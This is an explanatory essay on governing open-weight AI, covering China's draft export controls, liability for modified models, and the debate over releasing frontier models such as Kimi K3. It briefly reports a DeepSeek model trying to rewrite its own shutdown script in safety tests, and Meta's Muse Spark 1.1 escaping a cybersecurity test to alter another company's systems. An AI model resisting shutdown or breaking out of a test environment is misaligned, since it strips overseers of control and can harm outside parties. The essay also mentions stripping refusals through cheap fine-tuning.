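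On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. The draft fits Webster's expectation. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that it would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of AI technology that helps to find software vulnerabilities. The proposed treatment depends on how a technology leaves the country:

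| How the technology reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or paid access to a hosted model | Outside the controls |
| Through code, weights or papers that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Through a new open-source release | An automatic licence, usually granted on filing |
| Through installation on a customer's servers abroad | A licence for restricted technology |
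| Through a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | An automatic licence in lower-risk cases |

China would control the transfer of the technology itself but not the use of hosted models. The American order of June 2026 did nearly the reverse, restricting foreigners' use of a hosted model.

Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the public could comment on the draft until 15 November. One part was binding immediately, requiring exporters to register certain technology transfers from 16 October while they waited for the final rules, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account linked to state television, reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had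 registered for open release and for licensing their models overseas.

The policy has tightened, but it doesn't yet stop companies from publishing. More importantly, companies now have to go to the authorities before some releases. Officials who grant every licence automatically this year could start refusing some next year without needing a new system. It's also unclear how the ministries would classify a general model that its developer has trained to find vulnerabilities, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. The automatic licence presumably wouldn't help if they decided that a model contained banned technology.

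Companies are adding limits of their own. On 3 December DeepSeek published a risk policy that requires separate approval to release a model's weights, even if the company has already approved the model for its online service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones, which is a version of the marginal-risk test. The policy is a company's promise, which DeepSeek can change. It came about a week after outside testers found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's safeguards, compared with 12% when filters were on. People who run downloaded weights may not have those filters.

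### What happens to people who download or modify a model?

Most of these rules apply to developers, exporters or public services. They place almost no obligations on someone who downloads K3 to edit a novel, although ordinary criminal law still applies to anyone who uses it for fraud or hacking.

| Regime | Downloading a model for private use | Modifying a model and publishing or selling it |
|---|---|---|
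| US federal government | No general duty or ban | No general duty, though bills would bar some sales to federal agencies |
| California | No duty under SB 53 | Probably no duty unless the new training is itself on a frontier scale |
| European Union | No duty under the AI Act | Duties for a major modification, or for supplying a high-risk product |
| China | No filing under the 2023 rules | A possible filing for a public service, and registration for some exports |

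Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If K3 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the company would need about 7 × 10²⁴ to reach that threshold, which few could afford. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation of the law, and a court could disagree.

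A small change to a model can make it more dangerous. Removing K3's refusals would take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, so whoever removed them would probably not become responsible for the new version under the AI Act's rules for models. That person might also be anonymous. California's vetoed bill would have kept the original developer responsible for the new version, at least for models above the bill's threshold.

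The American procurement proposals take the opposite approach and still apply after a model has been modified. The Senate's draft covers "derivative models", including those fine-tuned, compressed, merged or distilled from a listed company's model. Thomson Reuters adapted its document-review model from Alibaba's Qwen, so the Defense Department probably could not use it. The government could check for merging by comparing weights, as Nex-AGI did in Rio de Janeiro. Distillation is much harder to prove, because the new model may have a different design and share no weights with the old one. The department would often have to rely on what the supplier told it.

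## Should the most capable models be released openly?

Governments have mostly left developers to decide whether to publish their best models. Most people in this debate would neither ban open release altogether nor publish every future model whatever it could do. They disagree about who should set a limit on release, and whether a limit in one country would achieve much while companies elsewhere kept publishing.

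### What should be open?

In 2016 the philosopher Nick Bostrom knew of no academic work that dealt directly with the subject. His paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; journal version 2017) divided openness into several choices, since a developer can share one thing and keep another secret.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Source code and scientific ideas | Useful now, but may tighten a later race |
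| Data | Much the same, with added privacy problems |
| Safety methods | Good, unless they give away too much else |
| Current abilities and forecasts | Helps outsiders prepare, but may intensify the race |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust between rivals |

Trained weights are not on the list, and publishing them gives away more than publishing source code does.

Bostrom expected almost any kind of openness to do good in the short term. Copying a program costs next to nothing, so giving it away lets more people benefit. In the longer term, companies may spend less on research if they can't profit from the results. So he thought that a law or custom forcing developers to be open might speed up progress or slow it down, but that a single laboratory choosing to be more open would probably speed it up.

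His main worry was the final stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people. Suppose a system works, but its developer needs another six months to make it safe. A developer with a year's lead can take that time, but if competitors have the same code, the lead may be only two months. The developer then has to skip the safety work or let a less careful competitor go first. A safety method that makes the system much slower creates the same problem.

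Outsiders might also make the system safer. Bostrom thought developers could deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its ability, because they get less feedback on safety. Safety research might therefore gain more from outside help than other research would.

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were so close in the AI race that a six-month pause by one of them would probably have given the lead to another closed developer, even without open release. Open models would matter more if all three agreed to pause, because open developers a few months behind could catch up during the pause.

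A laboratory could publish while the stakes are low and stop later. Bostrom pointed out that if a laboratory keeps this option, it can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. When he wrote this, openness was part of OpenAI's public identity, but the company later kept its methods for GPT-4 secret.

### Can other arrangements do the same job?

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) identify three things people want openness to achieve and ask whether a developer could achieve each with less risk.

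One aim of open release is to let outsiders find faults. A company can pay the public to report simple faults without publishing its model. An early OpenAI trial attracted more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 in prizes, though they revealed few problems that its own testers had missed. To study more complicated faults, researchers may have to retrain the model or look inside it. Seger and colleagues suggest giving researchers special access through the developer's servers, or a "gated download", in which only vetted people receive the weights.

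Open release also aims to speed up progress. It helps most with new applications, since thousands of people can adapt a model to their own needs. It helps less with building stronger models, which takes computing power that most outsiders don't have.

The last aim is to spread control over AI. Open release lets more people build with a model and keep the profits, but it gives the general public little say in how companies and governments use AI. It may also strengthen the company that releases the model, because outsiders improve its product for free. To give the public more control, Seger and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, regulation, or a "golden share", held by a trust run for the public, that can outvote all other shares in a company.

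They conclude that some future models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. A developer can publish later but can't take a release back, so waiting has value. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring $1 billion in benefits a year for three years but has a 5% chance of enabling a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected value of publishing now is $3 billion minus $5 billion, a loss of $2 billion. If the developer waits a year, learns whether the model is dangerous and publishes only if it isn't, the expected value is 95% of the remaining $2 billion, or $1.9 billion. With these benefits and costs, waiting is better whenever the chance of disaster is above about 1%.

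This assumes that a year of testing gives the right answer and that nobody else publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime. The second assumption is hard to defend when several companies release strong open models every year.

The alternatives to open release also depend on someone's permission. A company can pick friendly auditors or refuse a critical researcher, so Seger and colleagues want an independent body to decide who gets access. Even a customer in good standing lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nineteen days in June 2026, and a few weeks later Hugging Face could not get closed models to help investigate a break-in. A gated download would have avoided both problems, because the recipient would have had a copy of the model.

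### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

The debate intensified greatly after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Researchers worried instead about losing access to such models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

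On 24 July a large group of companies led by Nvidia published an open letter against restrictions. Their case, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is largely economic. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can use an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. Competition between developers, cloud companies and chip makers lowers costs. Customers can control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier.

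These claims fit what companies and public offices have done with open models. But a cheaper model brings these benefits even if it is some way behind the frontier, so the claims don't show that developers should publish the most capable models.

The signatories also defend open weights on security grounds. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and nobody can easily trace modified versions. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter compares open weights with open-source software, which became more secure because many people could examine it.

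The comparison only partly works, because nobody can find and correct a faulty line in a model's weights. People also have different reasons to install a correction. Seger and colleagues note that an ordinary security update protects the person who installs it, but a safety update often stops an AI model from doing something. A user who wants that function has a reason to keep the old version.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the company's website on 27 July that it had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. A ban on Chinese models would do little for security, because the people most likely to misuse them aren't legitimate American businesses.

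Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military domination or repression. This danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the model's weights. He therefore wants stricter controls on chips and on industrial-scale distillation. He also wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, to address the risks of cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't behave as intended. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

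He also rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, while the signatories mostly discuss cybersecurity, where defenders can act much faster. Both sides could be right about their own examples, and a single general-purpose model may be capable in both fields.

Amodei doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails. A closed model with dangerous abilities might pass because its developer can filter requests and close accounts. An open model with the same abilities would probably fail, because the testers would have to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. Applying the same rule to both could therefore stop companies from publishing the most capable models. That may be the right result if the danger is real, but a company that publishes its models has good reason to ask about the consequences of failing before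 it accepts the tests.

Better safeguards could change this. Amodei mentions research on training models in separable modules, which might let a developer leave a dangerous ability out of the released version. It is too early to assume this will work for the most capable models.

### How much do the companies' motives matter?

Critics of the closed laboratories, such as David Sacks, suspect these companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that officially protect the public but in practice protect established companies. The Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* connects Amodei's warnings with Anthropic's hopes of a stock-market valuation near $1 trillion. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* urges companies to compete on the value of their products instead of asking the government to keep open models out.

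Anthropic has a strong interest in the outcome, since it loses revenue whenever a customer switches to an open model. But Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Google and OpenAI, which also depend on selling access to closed models, signed the letter. Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that refused. Commercial interest alone therefore doesn't explain which laboratories signed. Signing also required little of Google and OpenAI, because the letter didn't commit them to publishing their best models.

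The signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, cloud companies rent out the servers, and software companies want cheaper models to build on. These motives are a reason to check everyone's claims, but they aren't evidence of whether a published model would help someone make a virus.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objected to open weights on economic grounds. He called them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models, and predicted that a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. A reply in Truth on the Market argued that free software didn't need state ownership, and that companies made a lot of money from products built on the free operating system Linux. It also argued that customers will pay for the best model if they still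 want it, and that the premium wasn't worth the price if they don't.

That answers the prediction of communism better than the worry about investment. Suppose a new model costs $5 billion to develop and earns an extra $1 billion a month until an open model matches it. The company makes $3 billion if that takes eight months but loses $1 billion if it takes four, even though customers valued the model highly while it was ahead. Whether Ball is right therefore depends partly on how far behind open models are. Even if open release slows progress, someone who shares Bostrom's fear of a race might welcome that.

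### Should safety reviews cover open models?

The White House exempted open models from its voluntary tests on 4 August. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include the powerful ones. The testing framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public couldn't check what it required.

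Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued in Tech Policy Press that the exemption made no sense. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 had broken out of a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and MacCarthy asked why it should face less testing just because people could download it.

Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, so critics often object that testing them is pointless. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without safeguards how to make poliovirus and got an answer, though not necessarily a correct or new one. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove closed models' safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. That is true, but it usually takes more work, and the provider may notice. A better response is to test the model with its safeguards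 removed to learn what an attacker could do with it, as OpenAI did before publishing its gpt-oss models.

Tests also need consequences, and MacCarthy would ban models that fail. He compares the objection that criminals would ignore the ban to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He argues that governments restrict guns anyway, and that most people who want a large model need a site like Hugging Face or a cloud company, which governments can regulate. He is probably right that a ban would make a banned model much less convenient to use, but model weights are far easier to copy than guns.

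MacCarthy sees foreign companies and servers as the main obstacle and wants an agreement with China. The United States could open its market to models from any country that pass the tests. Anthropic's proposal also depends on global testing, and Amodei thinks China might cooperate because AI-made biological weapons would threaten it too. Such an agreement is easier to imagine for biology than for hacking, which the two governments use against each other.

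Others fear that safety rules will give closed companies an advantage. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that if American rules penalise open models, other countries will take the lead in them. Such rules would also concentrate power in a few closed companies, which might then shape regulation in their own favour. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* adds that restricting one provider may control only who can easily use a capability, not the capability itself.

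The August exemption had the opposite bias because, as Forkast points out, closed developers faced the delay and expense of a review and open developers did not. Whether review favours closed companies therefore depends on its design. A long and expensive test would hurt small developers most, whether or not they release their models openly. Public funding for tests and a high threshold for requiring them would reduce that problem, but neither would help an open developer whose model fails because people can remove its safeguards.

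### Does open release prevent a concentration of power?

Supporters of open release have a political argument that goes back at least to OpenAI's founding. Elon Musk, one of the founders, said in 2015 that the best defence was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is dangerous for a few companies or one state to control the most powerful AI.
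2. Publishing the most powerful models prevents this.
3. Developers should therefore publish them.

Concentrated control of AI is widely considered dangerous. Amodei fears control by an authoritarian state, while the letter's signatories fear dependence on a few closed companies. It is much less certain that releasing models openly prevents this concentration.

Publishing some models doesn't stop a government from keeping a better one secret. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese laboratory trains in secret for the army and the security services. Open models from other developers might help the Chinese government's opponents, but the government would still have its secret model.

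Running the largest models is also expensive. On K3's Hugging Face page, a user in *System requirements?* estimated that running the model takes 35 Nvidia H100s, costing $875,000 to $1.4 million. Another user, in *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, objected that this ignored K3's compact number format and estimated that it needs about 21, which would cost $525,000 to $840,000 at the same prices. These estimates are informal, but almost no individual could afford even the lower one.

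Renting access to K3 through a host is far cheaper than running it independently. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* lists a price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that price, K3 can read a 5,000-token letter and write a 1,000-token reply for three cents. Open release therefore lets almost anyone use K3 through a host, but very few people can run it themselves.

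Power may also depend on how many copies of a model someone can run. If a university has 21 chips, enough for one copy, and a large company has 210,000, the company can run 10,000 copies of the same model. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it launched K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

Bostrom anticipated this problem. If everyone has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come from data and computing power, so influence over AI will tend to follow existing wealth and power. He also gave a simple model of the opposite case, in which ideas are scarce. Suppose building an advanced system takes k key ideas, and one researcher finds each of them at a rate of r a year. A group of n researchers who have to discover everything themselves succeed within y years with probability

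(1 − e^(−nry))^k

In a model that Bostrom called too simple to be realistic, suppose one person has about a 10% chance of finding any given idea. If a system needs five ideas, a group of ten is nearly 13,000 times as likely to succeed as one person. If four of the ideas are public, the group is less than seven times as likely to succeed. Sharing ideas therefore helps small teams a lot when they mainly lack ideas, but much less when they mainly lack chips. AI in 2026 needs both ideas and chips.

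Open release reduces the power a company has over its customers when it alone controls a model. Such a company can raise its price or refuse to serve a customer. With an open model, the customer can switch to another host, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out. But this protection lasts only as long as someone keeps publishing models good enough to compete.

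Even if publishing models prevented concentration of power, that wouldn't mean developers should always publish, because spreading a dangerous ability can be worse than concentrating it. Bostrom imagines a case where a destructive organism becomes cheap to make but protection against it remains very expensive. Each additional independent group that can make the organism raises the chance that one of them will release it, perhaps by accident. Competition law, taxes and public oversight could also limit the power of AI companies without giving everyone dangerous abilities. The argument for publishing to prevent concentration is therefore strongest for models that are useful and expensive but can't help someone kill large numbers of people.

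### What would the middle options have changed for Kimi K3?

Several proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. K3 is a hard test for them because most of them originate in the United States and Europe, and K3 came from a company based elsewhere.

**Tiered release.** Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could stay fully open. For riskier ones, vetted researchers could download copies under security rules like those of UK Biobank, which holds medical data. Others could use the model in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them. Models restricted to vetted researchers can also leak, as Meta's Llama did in 2023.

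For K3, either Moonshot would have had to adopt this system or the Chinese government would have had to impose it. An American rule could have kept K3 off American hosting services, but not off Chinese ones.

British and American government testers examined K3 before the weights were released. Their results gave defenders useful information, but the testers had no power to stop the release. A compulsory American test might have led American hosts to drop the model, while downloads elsewhere continued.

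**Delayed release.** Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after launching the model. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably about six. If Moonshot had waited three months instead, the weights would have come out in mid-October, about nine months after a closed model reached the same level. That would have allowed enough time for the nine months of repairs in the earlier example.

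The delay would have been expensive for Moonshot, which couldn't serve all its customers on its own chips. During those months, it could have let selected hosts run K3 and required them to monitor its use. That would have served more customers without putting the weights on the open internet. A competitor might still have published a similar model first.

American antitrust law bans agreements that restrain trade, so rival laboratories are wary of working together even on safety. According to Lawfare, this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic included only publicly released models when they tested each other's in 2025. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed a legal safe harbour for laboratories that cooperate on security threats, including theft and distillation. In return, the laboratories would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed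 an independent risk evaluation.

This wouldn't have stopped K3, but it might have given customers a good American alternative. It also lets the largest companies cooperate more closely, which is awkward for anyone worried about concentration. The public would have to trust that the cooperation stayed within its limits. The schedule could also pressure the evaluators to pass a model on time.

*Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" models for outsiders to study. These would help researchers investigate closed models at less risk, though a small model may lack the large one's most worrying abilities. The rule would have made little difference to K3, since Moonshot published the full model.

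| Option | Who would have had to act | Likely effect on K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered release | Moonshot or the Chinese government | Vetted researchers get the weights and others use a hosted version |
| Voluntary test | The testers, since K3 was already online | Defenders learn about its abilities, as they did |
| Compulsory American test | The US government | American hosts might drop it, but foreign downloads continue |
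| Three-month delay | Moonshot or the Chinese government | The weights come out in mid-October |
| Safe harbour | Congress and American laboratories | No direct effect, but K3 might face more American competition |

The Chinese government was the only one that could have delayed the release of K3's weights or limited who got them. Its draft licensing system for open releases might give it a way to do so with later models. American rules would mainly have affected American developers, hosts and customers.

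### Which disagreements are about facts?

Better evidence could narrow some of these disputes. Tests can show what a model adds to the tools people already have, which is the purpose of the marginal-risk method. Records of attacks and repairs can show whether access helps defenders more than attackers in a particular field. Investment figures over several years would show whether open competition makes companies spend less on frontier research. Whether China would enforce an agreement on testing is also a factual question, though nobody can settle it before trying such an agreement.

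Evidence won't settle who should bear the burden of proof. The letter's signatories want protections against "real and demonstrated harms". Seger and colleagues want a careful risk assessment first, because a release is irreversible. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues for openness by default, even at the frontier, while managing the uncertain risks. Two people could agree that a model has a 1% chance of helping to cause a disaster and still disagree about publishing it, because one of them gives much more weight to the worst outcome. Spending on resilience would make the choice easier for both, since it reduces the damage no matter who publishes a model.

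People also differ about whose interests count. Bostrom notes that nearly 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive now could gain a lot if advanced AI arrives sooner and extends lives. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations may accept a long delay to reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe.

People also disagree about national advantage. The industry letter and Amodei's reply both assume that American leadership in AI is desirable. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, criticises Washington for treating AI mainly as a security asset to keep from its enemies. An official in Kenya may care less about which country leads than about whether a hospital there can still use the model if relations with Washington or Beijing get worse.
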